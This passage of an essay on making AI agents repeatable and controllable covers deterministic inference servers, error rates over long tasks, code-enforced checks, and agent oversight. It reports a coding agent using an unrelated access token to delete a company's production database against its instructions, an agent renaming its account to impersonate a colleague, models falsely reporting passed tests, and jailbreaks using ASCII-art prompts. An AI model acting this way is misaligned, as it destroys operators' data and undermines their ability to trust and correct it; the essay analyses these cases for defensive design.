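Some of the mismatches arose because FA3 chooses between versions of the calculation using a length limit for the whole batch, so a long request can affect a short one in the same batch. Qin and colleagues do not necessarily regard such cases as bugs, and a mismatch in the scores need not change the wording of the answer. But an operator who relied on the mode's name would have been wrong about what the mode guaranteed.

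Vosti, the team's own server, fixes one way of calculating when it starts up with a given model and machine, and uses it for every request. The team proved that Vosti meets the definition, and software checked the proof. One half of the proof covers scheduling and storage. It shows that every stored result equals the one the model would compute from scratch, and that each step of the server's work preserves this, so reusing a result cannot change a score. The other half covers the arithmetic and shows that a request goes through the same operations in the same order whether it is processed alone or with others. The proof assumes that some things are correct, including the compiler, the chip and the link between its two halves. It also took a great deal of work, with about 65,000 lines of proof for an engine of 14,000 lines. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

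Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, but more slowly than SGLang's repeatable modes and the ordinary modes of both programs, so the strongest guarantee comes with a loss of speed. Hatta calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. That looks right for a model running on one fixed configuration, where engineers went from a blog post to a checked proof in about a year.

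### What the airline could switch on

Little of this helps an airline that rents its model from a provider. The provider may let it set the temperature and the seed, but neither controls the batch size. Users can no longer set the temperature on several reasoning models, including GPT-5. The airline can ask for a fixed model version where the provider allows it, and it can record every input and output. To guarantee the same output for the same input, it would need a provider that offers a switch like the one in LLM-42, or an open-weight model on its own server.

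An airline that runs its own server might not need any special arithmetic. Gond and colleagues note that a server becomes deterministic if it stops batching requests, but they reject this option because it wastes so much capacity. That would be impractical for a provider with millions of customers, but an airline with a thousand hospital cases a year has only about three a day. It could process them one at a time, with the same software on the same machine, and configure the server not to reuse stored results.

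### What repeatability leaves untouched

The airline's agent would then always give the same answer to the same letter, but that answer might be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a server that returns zero for every score and always picks token number zero would satisfy their definition. Traversal's objection also still applies, because a passenger who words the same request differently may get a different decision.

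The definition also holds the prompt fixed, and an agent's prompt includes whatever its tools have returned. To replay a run from last March, an engineer needs the web pages and booking records as they were then, so the airline has to store every tool result along with the letter. A new model version, a new compiler or a different kind of chip changes W, and Qin and colleagues make no guarantees from one W to another. If the airline replaces its servers, it may have to keep an old one to reproduce last year's disputed refusals.

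Repeatability can hide a weakness. The ten sampled runs showed that the agent was unsure about this letter. At temperature zero, all ten might have approved, and nobody would have noticed that the model gave refusal a probability of 0.2. A careful tester would therefore vary the seed and record each one, so that he could find the refusals and replay them.

Advocates of determinism can accept all these limits because they don't need determinism to make the agent correct. A deterministic server gives the airline's engineer a version of Dijkstra's reflex. If the same case comes out differently on Tuesday than on Monday, the letter, a tool result, the seed, the model or the machine must have changed, and he can find out which.

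## The case for confining variation to part of the system

Even when an agent is repeatable, a model still decides the refund. People who take the middle position would rather move that decision out of the model. They let the model vary where the work needs judgement, such as reading a passenger's letter, and use ordinary code for everything that can be written as a rule. Mandl and colleagues call the part of a process in which the model may vary a "controlled variation space".

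### Why long tasks press the point

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, independently of the other steps. It will complete a 30-step task without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). To reach 95%, it would have to get each step right 99.83% of the time. If error-free code handles 25 of the steps, leaving five to the model, the chance of success rises to about 90%.

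Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s has about

ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For even odds, that is 34 steps at 98% and 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by having models keep a running total over many turns, and found that a model made more mistakes when they planted wrong totals in its history. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness.

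It is unclear how closely real tasks follow the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might run a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, call independent errors "a useful null model", which seems about right.

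Repair changes the result a good deal. If the agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, it completes n steps with probability

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With e at 2% and n at 30, repairing half the errors raises the chance of success from 55% to 74%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 94%. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using models from 2025 and early 2026 repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. They repaired 55% of their errors in desktop tasks but only a third in web tasks.

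Agents that recover from their errors can still fail the task, though. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) counted 1,301 runs in which an agent recovered from every departure from the right path, and only 408 of them succeeded. Agents also overlook visible evidence of mistakes. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence of the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents overlook such evidence in general.

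In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually recovered when they got an explicit error message, but did worse when they forgot a step and got no warning. Fixed checks can therefore help agents recover as well as block their mistakes. For example, when a payment program rejects a refund and returns the reason, the agent can use that reason to work out what went wrong.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that corrected errors at every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes just over a million moves with 20 discs. For each move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the winner is right with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). If p is 98%, a lead of two votes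 would raise the success rate for 30 steps from 55% to about 99%. The system made every move correctly. But each move in this puzzle has one right answer, a program can check exactly whether two answers match, and the researchers knew the steps in advance. When a task meets these conditions, an ordinary program can often do all of it, as it can for this puzzle.

### Ways to confine a model

In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps and calls the model only inside some of them. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tried this with two small models on two invented tasks, calculating expected loan losses and classifying contract clauses. The program took the model through four stages, allowed one tool at each, and checked each tool's output before moving on. Dhage measured the share of 100 runs whose records exactly matched the most common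 one. For one model on the contract task, that share fell from 56% to 38%.

The tools, their order and the results were almost the same every time, so the workflow had not made the agent more erratic. But the record also included a plan that the model wrote in its own words before it started, so a run that planned to "load_document" did not match one that planned to "Load Document". Dhage then made the model write its plan in a fixed format, rejected plans that broke the format, and logged only the approved version. The share of matching runs rose to 100% in three of the four combinations of model and task, and to 98% in the fourth. Much of that gain came from no longer recording differences that had never affected the work. One model took over 40% longer than it had without a workflow, while the other got faster.

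An operator therefore has to decide which differences count, and Mandl and colleagues build their scheme around that decision. Before a run, the operator lists the properties of the result that later steps will use. If y is a result, π(y) is that list filled in for y, and two results y and y′ are equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

An exit check accepts an output y only if its listed properties, π(y), meet conditions that the operator fixed beforehand and the model cannot change. In the paper's example, a coding agent has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. One run uses a software library that the company has not approved, and the check rejects it. Two other runs write quite different code with the same listed properties, and the check would accept either. If nobody specified whether an account number may contain lower-case letters, the check could accept one version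 that allows them and another that refuses them.

A simpler check is to require a fixed output format. The operator asks the agent for a date and one of four listed reasons instead of a paragraph, and software rejects anything else. This catches a missing date but not a wrong one.

Checkpoints help after something has gone wrong. *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)*, by DBOS, which sells checkpointing software, describes saving the result of every model call and tool call in a database. An engineer can then reload a run from just before the mistake, change the faulty step, and continue from there. This provides some of the benefits of a deterministic server, even if the airline rents its model, because the replay reuses saved results instead of generating new ones.

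Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not always fix an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to the point before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring a checkpoint also does not undo what the agent has done outside its own state. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have left the account with the wrong name.

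A restored agent may also repeat a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a key to each request, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same key. But a model may word the second request differently, and a key calculated from its text would not match the first. The airline's code should calculate the key from the booking number instead.

The most restrictive design uses the model only before the work begins. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a program from a specification, and the program goes into service only after passing tests of its security, syntax, execution and accuracy. It then runs unchanged, much as Sklar and Traversal recommend for repeated work. The system succeeded on 96% of 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and filling in its inputs, and the tests caught all 16 failures before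 the programs went into use. Writing the program used 9,600 tokens, compared with 552 for each request sent to a model, so the system used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests.

Salesforce, which sells agents for customer service, arranges some of these methods in a scale of control. Its product managers Kharrat and van Leuken describe six levels:

| Level | What the company adds | What the model still decides |
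|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of the available actions | Which action to take, and when |
| 2 | Written instructions | The same, guided by the instructions |
| 3 | Access to company data | The same, with better information |
| 4 | Stored facts, such as order details | The same, with facts kept between steps |
| 5 | Actions that run as fixed code | When to call each action |
| 6 | A script with compulsory steps and branches | Only what the script leaves open |

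The levels on the scale are unevenly spaced. The first four can make a good choice more likely, but the model can still make a bad one. At the fifth, code determines how an action works, though the model can still call it at the wrong time. Only the script can guarantee that an identity check comes before a refund.

### The refund agent rebuilt

Trooskens and colleagues describe a health insurance system that would suit the airline with few changes. A model reads a patient's notes and fills in four facts, including whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. If a blood test result looks impossible, code sends the file to a person. Otherwise, the code applies the insurer's rules to approve or deny the drug.

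In the airline's version, the model would read the letter and the hospital certificate and fill in a short form with the passenger's name, the reason she missed the flight and the dates she was in hospital. It could enter "unclear" in any field. Code would fetch the booking, compare the names and dates, and apply the fare rules. It would take the sum from the booking record, not from the letter. The model could then write a courteous reply giving the decision and the sum, but it could not change either.

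Mandl and colleagues would base the strictness of each check on how easily somebody can verify the result and whether its effect can be reversed. A refund is easy to check against the rules but hard to get back, so the check has to come before the payment. A refusal is easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices that it was wrong. Mandl and colleagues suggest sampling or later review for such cases. The airline gets about three hospital cases a day, so it could go further and have a clerk look at every case the code would refuse and every form marked "unclear".

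It should also limit payments to, say, $500 per refund and $5,000 a day. The daily limit matters more, since an agent limited to $500 per refund could still issue a thousand refunds. With both limits, the airline knows the most it can lose in a day, even if the model misreads every letter.

Suppose a hospital certificate entitles the passenger to her money, and the airline repeats its ten runs. If the two refusals came from runs that stopped at the words "non-refundable fare", they will disappear, because the code applies the medical rule every time. The wording of the reply will still vary, and the entries on the form may vary too if the certificate is hard to read. Perhaps eight runs enter 3 March, the day of the flight, and two read the 3 as an 8. The eight runs pay the same sum, and the other two go to a clerk, which delays the refund by a day instead of denying it. All ten runs could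 also misread the date in the same way, and the code would then handle them all identically, using the wrong date.

If the policy allows staff to give refunds in cases of hardship but doesn't require them to, an exit check would pass both approvals and refusals. The airline would have to replace this discretion with a rule or leave these cases to its staff.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The payment limit has to be in the payment system, where the agent cannot get round it. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, learned a similar lesson on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login did not match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway,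 which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone, and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume seemed to be gone too.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent's written instructions prohibited unrequested destructive actions. When Crane later asked why it had deleted the data, the agent listed the rules it had broken. He concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". In Salesforce's terms, PocketOS had relied on level 2.

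Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

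Nobody knows how many of ten runs would have deleted the database, but even a deterministic agent might have deleted it every time. Repeatability would have helped an engineer study the command only after the data was gone. If the agent's token could only have managed web addresses, the data would have survived any command the agent tried. The 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible without making the agent more predictable. AWS's *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, so that an unexpected decision can affect only the systems the agent was meant to use.

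This is a single incident, and tight permissions would not have helped if the agent's task had required the power to delete volumes. They also do not prevent wrong decisions that the agent is authorized to make, such as refusing a refund it should have granted. They do limit the size of the loss, and an operator can work out that limit without knowing how much the agent varies.

### New cases and lost freedom

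Critics of this approach point out that rules fail on new cases. Kharrat and van Leuken describe older chatbots that followed a fixed tree of questions and failed when a customer wrote something the tree did not cover. Trooskens and colleagues measured a similar weakness on 5,680 invoices, where a program that looked for fixed text patterns read only 20.3% of the key fields correctly. When the program instead called a model to read each field, it got 80.0% right, the same as a model that handled the whole job.

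That result supports the middle position as much as the objection, since the model handles unfamiliar wording while the code still controls the order. This arrangement doesn't help with an unfamiliar kind of case. Suppose a passenger missed her flight because health officials had quarantined her, and she encloses their notice instead of a hospital certificate. If the form offers only "illness" or "other", the model may force her case into one of them, and the code would then apply the wrong rule. Mandl and colleagues recommend letting the model stop and ask for review, because requiring an answer encourages guessing. Reviews take staff time. If one case in ten is unclear, a clerk reads a hundred files a year, which is manageable, but at one in two the airline has automated rather little. The model also has to recognise that a case is new, and no output format can guarantee that it will.

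The other objection is that confinement gives up the flexibility that people use agents for. In the rebuilt refund system, the model no longer chooses the next action, so the system is closer to the payroll program than to an agent. Schmid's customer, who wrote to cancel and then accepted half price, would be stuck again unless somebody had written a branch for her case. Chen and colleagues also report that breaking tasks down more elaborately does not always help, and that beyond some point extra structure makes results worse.

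Defenders can reply that the airline never needed an agent for this job, because it knows the steps of a refund and only the reading requires judgement. Trooskens and colleagues recommend agents, rather than their own method, for open-ended tasks in which the steps have to be discovered along the way.

For those tasks, the operator can restrict the agent's effects while leaving it free to choose its steps. Mandl and colleagues cite GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on a separate copy of a project with restricted network access. It can read, write and revise freely, but it cannot approve its own work or merge it into the main version. This keeps most of the flexibility if the work can wait for a check and checking it is much easier than doing it. A support agent's effects are harder to confine in a live conversation, because a promise of half price reaches the customer as soon as the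 agent makes it. For actions that are both irreversible and hard to check, Mandl and colleagues recommend human approval or no model at all. They have not yet tested where such boundaries work best.

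## The case that agents are not like staff

Mandl and colleagues recommend human approval for the riskiest actions, a method organisations developed for checking people. A supervisor who countersigns a clerk's refunds knows roughly which files to worry about, and the clerk knows that the supervisor may look. Critics of the staff comparison think much of this works only because the clerk is a person, and they doubt that organisations can get dependable results from agents by checking their output in the same way. The objection would stand even if agents and clerks varied equally, because two workers with the same error rate can need quite different supervision.

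### Nothing to lose

Unlike the airline's clerk, the agent has no salary, career or reputation among colleagues. Matthew Kropp of the consultancy BCG told Fortune (2026) that AI "can't be hired or fired" and has no performance reviews.

When a supervisor spot-checks one file in twenty, a clerk has a reason to take care over all twenty, because the clerk does not know which one will be checked. The same check gives an agent no such reason. If the agent makes 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 hospital cases in a year, the supervisor will find two or three of them. The rest will stand unless somebody uses those two or three to work out what is wrong with the agent.

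Because an agent has nothing at stake, it also lacks some of a clerk's temptations, such as hiding a mistake to protect a bonus or approving a refund for a friend. But its reports can still be unreliable. Fowler, for example, got reports from models that tests had passed when they had failed.

### Lessons that stay behind

A clerk who wrongly refuses a hospital case and is told about the mistake will probably remember it. A language model normally doesn't change from one run to the next, so any lesson has to be saved as text, in a conversation or a file of notes, and included in the next run's input.

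*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such text helps on six kinds of task, including poker and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents in some tables and dollars in others. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so it helps to work out the naming scheme early. Halfway through, the researchers rename some tables, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

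They ran each system both with its history and with a fresh start for every question, and calculated

gain = (score with history − score from fresh starts) / (maximum score − score from fresh starts)

An agent that scores 0.40 from fresh starts and 0.55 with its history, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, averaged 25.4%. Software designed to manage an agent's memory did not improve on plain history. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from its plain history and about the same with a memory program called Mem0. With ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, it gained only 8.6%, at more than three times the cost. Agents often held on to an early mistaken belief after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

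Stored notes can even make an agent perform worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, describes an experiment in which a model kept condensing its notes. The notes helped at first, but as the condensing went on, the agent did worse than it would have with no memory.

Experience can still make an agent faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, several series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. A quarter of the way through, agents that had kept their work from earlier problems scored an average of 24 points out of 100 higher than fresh copies of themselves. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs, so the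 small differences at the end mean little, but the early lead is large.

Neither team compared the agents with people, who also cling to mistaken beliefs, so the results don't show how much better a clerk would learn. The clearer difference for the airline is who does the work of learning. A supervisor can explain the medical rule to a clerk and expect her to apply it to the next case, even one that looks different. With an agent, an engineer has to put the correction into the instructions, the form or the code, and then test it. Every later run then has the correction, whereas a supervisor with twenty clerks has to make sure all twenty have understood.

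### Mistakes where nobody looks

Organisations design their checks around the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that such checks work because human error follows a pattern. People err at the edges of what they know, and more often when they are tired. Somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong and may well admit to not knowing calculus.

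In their view, language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects than people's, and models give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A company that wants to use a model for a business problem has to be sure that the model "won't forget what money is".

Mistakes are much easier for a reviewer to find when they are concentrated in the hard cases. Say that 200 of the airline's thousand hospital cases are hard, with foreign certificates or missing dates, and that a clerk makes 40 of her 50 mistakes on those. A supervisor who rereads the 200 hard files can find 40 mistakes. If an agent also makes 50 mistakes but spreads them evenly, the same 200 files contain only ten, and the supervisor would have to reread 800 to find 40. He might also miss mistakes in the files he rereads, because he would check the dates on a foreign certificate but might not think to check whether the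 agent had sent the refund to the hospital.

Schneier and Sanders give examples but no count of errors, and they wrote in January 2025, when models were much weaker. The airline should not assume its agent's mistakes are spread in this way. It can check by having clerks reread a random sample of files, including the easy ones, and note where the mistakes fall.

Schneier and Sanders also think that some of the strangeness is more human than it looks. Small changes in a question can alter a model's answer, but pollsters see the same effect in people. Models, like people, seem to remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be somebody else, also work on employees. But one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard characters,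 a trick that would not work on an employee.

They conclude that some checks designed for people will help with models, but that new ones are also needed. One new check, which a clerk would soon refuse to cooperate with, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers.

### One fault in many places

A person's mistake usually stays local, while a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it in every piece of software it works on (om.co, 2026). The same could happen at the airline after a storm, when thousands of passengers write in at once. A clerk who spends five minutes on each case decides 84 in a seven-hour day. If she has misread the rule on storm refunds, a supervisor who checks her files the next morning will find at most 84 mistakes. A hundred copies of an agent with the same misreading could make 100 mistakes in the first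 five minutes.

A daily limit on payments would soon stop the agents if they were approving too much, but it would not stop wrong refusals, which cost the airline no money when they happen.

An organisation can also spread an error through its staff, for example by printing the wrong rule in a training manual. But among a hundred clerks, there is a fair chance that one will question the rule. Copies of an agent share the same model, so they are more likely than clerks to misread a rule in the same way.

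Organisations also know less about how agents fail than about how staff fail. According to om.co, commercial aviation became very safe by documenting accidents over decades, and nobody has a comparable record for software written by AI.

### What the word "employee" does to a reviewer

Some companies have taken the comparison literally and given their agents names, job titles and managers. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, published in July 2026, Emma Wiles of Boston University and three BCG researchers, including Kropp, tested how this affects the people who check the work.

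Researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an account from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, that 31% said they already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation chart or work chart.

Each manager then had 20 minutes to review five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, in which the researchers had planted errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly told each one that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex who also reported to the manager (Dunham, 2026, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). The researchers got 813 usable responses.

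Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to how many errors they caught. But at companies that already listed agents on their org charts, managers who thought the work came from an AI employee caught about 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from an AI tool, and were more likely to ask somebody else to check it. Heil (2026), in a post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, reports from a later version of the paper that these managers caught 17% fewer errors and that their requests for further review rose by 22 percentage points, from a baseline of 50%. These managers also assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

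Wiles explains the effect by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. Somebody who makes an error in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but if they have started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think that Steve made it. One manager in the study worked with an agent named Kevin, and when something went wrong, people there said Kevin had made a mistake.

O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports that "people" caught 18% fewer errors but leaves out the important fact that the result comes from one subgroup.

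The subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies that listed agents, it had about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label, so a few unusually careful readers in one group could shift the result a good deal. The researchers used random assignment to balance the three groups by field, by how often the managers reviewed work and by how often they used AI, according to the plan they registered in January, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). They did not balance the groups by whether the company listed agents.

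Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways, and some divisions will show an effect by luck. If they test ten unrelated subgroups in which the label has no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Registering the main comparison in advance guards against this. But Heil notes that the division by organisation chart was not the main one the researchers had registered, and that some estimates are noisy.

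Even if the effect is real, the chart may not have caused it. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but companies chose whether to list agents on the chart. Those that did may also have busier managers, or managers who have used agents longer and trust them more.

The subgroup result is still plausible, even though the whole sample showed no effect. If the label cut error detection by 16% for 23% of managers and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be under 4%, which a study of this size could easily miss. The finding is worth testing again with a sample large enough to compare companies that list agents with those that don't.

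The extra reviews might also make up for some of the damage. Suppose that under the "tool" label a manager catches 60% of errors, and a second reviewer catches half of the rest. If 50% of cases get a second review, the two together catch 70%. Under the "employee" label, suppose the manager catches about 50% and asks for a second review in 72% of cases, which brings the total to about 68%. On these invented figures, the label hurts the company mostly by taking up reviewers' time. The researchers did not observe the later reviews, so nobody knows the real figures. Cost would matter too, since Krass reports that 98% of a control group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% when it was costly.

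The experiment supports the critics less than it seems to, because managers checked work most carefully when they thought a person had done it. Managers who took the comparison with staff seriously should have checked ALEX-3's work just as carefully. The researchers describe AI employees as "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates". A supporter of the comparison could therefore say that these companies adopted the language of management without the supervision. Critics can answer that calling an agent an employee tends to have this effect, and that an operator who wants careful review should call it a tool.

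### Staff whom nobody trusts

Some people in finance and security still compare agents to staff, but to staff who can't be trusted. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, an opinion piece for the financial news service Risk.net, argues that the uncertainty in generative AI requires risk managers to be more adversarial. Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk software company CompatibL, goes further in Energy Risk's *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant*. He thinks banks should watch the most advanced models as closely as they watch for rogue traders and fraudsters, because a model may lie and hide what it is doing.

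Security specialists call a person who misuses legitimate access an insider threat. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) suggests replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition so that it covers AI. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that some methods for managing human insiders also apply to AI. The PocketOS agent behaved much like an insider when it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's data.

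This version avoids several of the objections because it does not assume that the worker cares about its job or learns from a warning, and it limits what the worker can access instead of relying on good behaviour. Constant surveillance also suits agents better than people. It makes employees resentful, and the good ones may leave, but the airline can record every step of every run without losing an agent.

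Mannix and Sokol have different reasons for distrust, though, and the difference affects what a reviewer should look for. Deception leaves traces such as a false report or a deleted log. If the refund agent refuses one hospital case in five because of the random draw, it has concealed nothing and leaves no such traces. The airline would discover the problem only by comparing decisions on similar cases.

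### What an operator can do with a program

Supporters of the staff comparison can accept that agents differ from people but reply that some differences make agents easier to manage. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, treat research on human management as a source of ideas to test on agents. They acknowledge that agents lack human incentives, tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong, and work reliably only on shorter tasks than people do. But an operator can also roll an agent back and replay it, as with DBOS's checkpoints, or fork it by copying a run partway through and continuing the copies in different ways.

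The airline could investigate the two refusals with a fork, whereas it could not return a clerk to an earlier point in a case. An engineer would copy a run just before the agent opened the booking record, have one copy open the medical rules first, and see whether the decision changed. He would need to run several copies each way, since a single pair might differ by chance.

Perhaps the greater advantage is that an agent can be tested repeatedly on the same letter, whereas a clerk would remember her first decision. Two refusals in ten runs are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. With 200 refusals in 1,000 runs, the range narrows to between about 18% and 23%. At fifty cents each, 1,000 runs cost $500, and they can be run in parallel in an afternoon.

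The airline could also change only the passenger's name in the letter and run it another thousand times to see whether the agent treats some names worse than others. Testing its clerks the same way would take a great many clerks and a supply of convincing false letters. The results for one copy of the agent also apply to every other copy with the same model, settings and tools, while each new clerk needs her own probation period.

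These tests cover only the cases someone thinks to try, and the airline has to repeat them whenever the provider changes the model. A thousand good decisions on hospital certificates may be little evidence of how the agent will handle a quarantine notice. A supervisor could reasonably expect a clerk with the same record to handle the notice sensibly or ask about it. If Schneier and Sanders are right about where models go wrong, the airline has less reason to expect that of its agent and should test quarantine notices separately.

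## Does an agent need randomness?

Some writers treat variation as part of what makes a program an agent. ADTmag, for example, calls non-deterministic behaviour fundamental to agent-based thinking. If they were right, an airline's refund agent would no longer fully count as an agent once the airline made its behaviour repeatable.

A chess program suggests that an agent does not need randomness. It looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and plays the move that leads to the best one. With a fixed search depth and a single processor core, it always plays the same move in the same position, yet it pursues checkmate and responds to its opponent's moves. Randomness alone does not make something an agent either, since a die is unpredictable but has no goal. If the chess program sometimes played its second-best move at random, it would lose more games without becoming any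 more of an agent.

### Choice in a deterministic machine

Philosophers have long argued about a related question, whether people can choose freely if earlier events settle everything they do. Compatibilists think they can. Libertarians about free will (a term unrelated to the political movement) think a free choice requires a future that is still open. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Free will also requires more than agency in the engineers' sense, so a libertarian can deny that the chess program chooses freely and still agree that it plays to win.

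The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and goals instead of its parts. He called anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system, so predictability counts in favour of agency. If a program chose its moves at random, knowing its goals would not help anyone predict the next one.

List builds on Dennett and sets three conditions for free will. The system must act on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. List thinks even a deterministic machine can have alternatives, depending on how closely we describe it. Suppose we say only that the refund agent has read a letter and a certificate and aims to follow the airline's policy. Many exact states of the computer fit that description.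 Some lead to approval and others to refusal, so both are possible under the description, even if each exact state allows only one. List also thinks a choice can be predictable. He dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink at every restaurant, and he is still choosing the drink even though his friends can predict it.

He would not ascribe free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because we can explain what both do just as well without mentioning choices. His reason does not depend on their being deterministic.

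Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, applied the same conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and to a fictional military drone. He concluded that both meet all three (Aalto University, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, 2025). Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects such conclusions. Keshet thinks a language model's output has meaning only for the people who read it, just as a thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for its readers, and that the model cannot commit itself to an action or answer for it. Another critique of List, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes functional autonomy from a kind that requires consciousness.

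List and Keshet disagree about whether an AI system could have free will, but neither thinks a random draw would provide it. Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". An airline that wants to keep the draw needs a more practical reason, such as better results.

### When a fixed rule is best

Part of the practical question has a mathematical answer. A finite Markov decision process is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The process is fully observed if the agent always knows which state it is in. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

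r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In every process of this kind, some deterministic policy is optimal. To see why, let V*(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onwards. Taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards is worth

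Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. If the agent picks its action at random, its choice is worth a weighted average of these values, and an average can't be larger than the largest value in it. The agent therefore does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest Q*.

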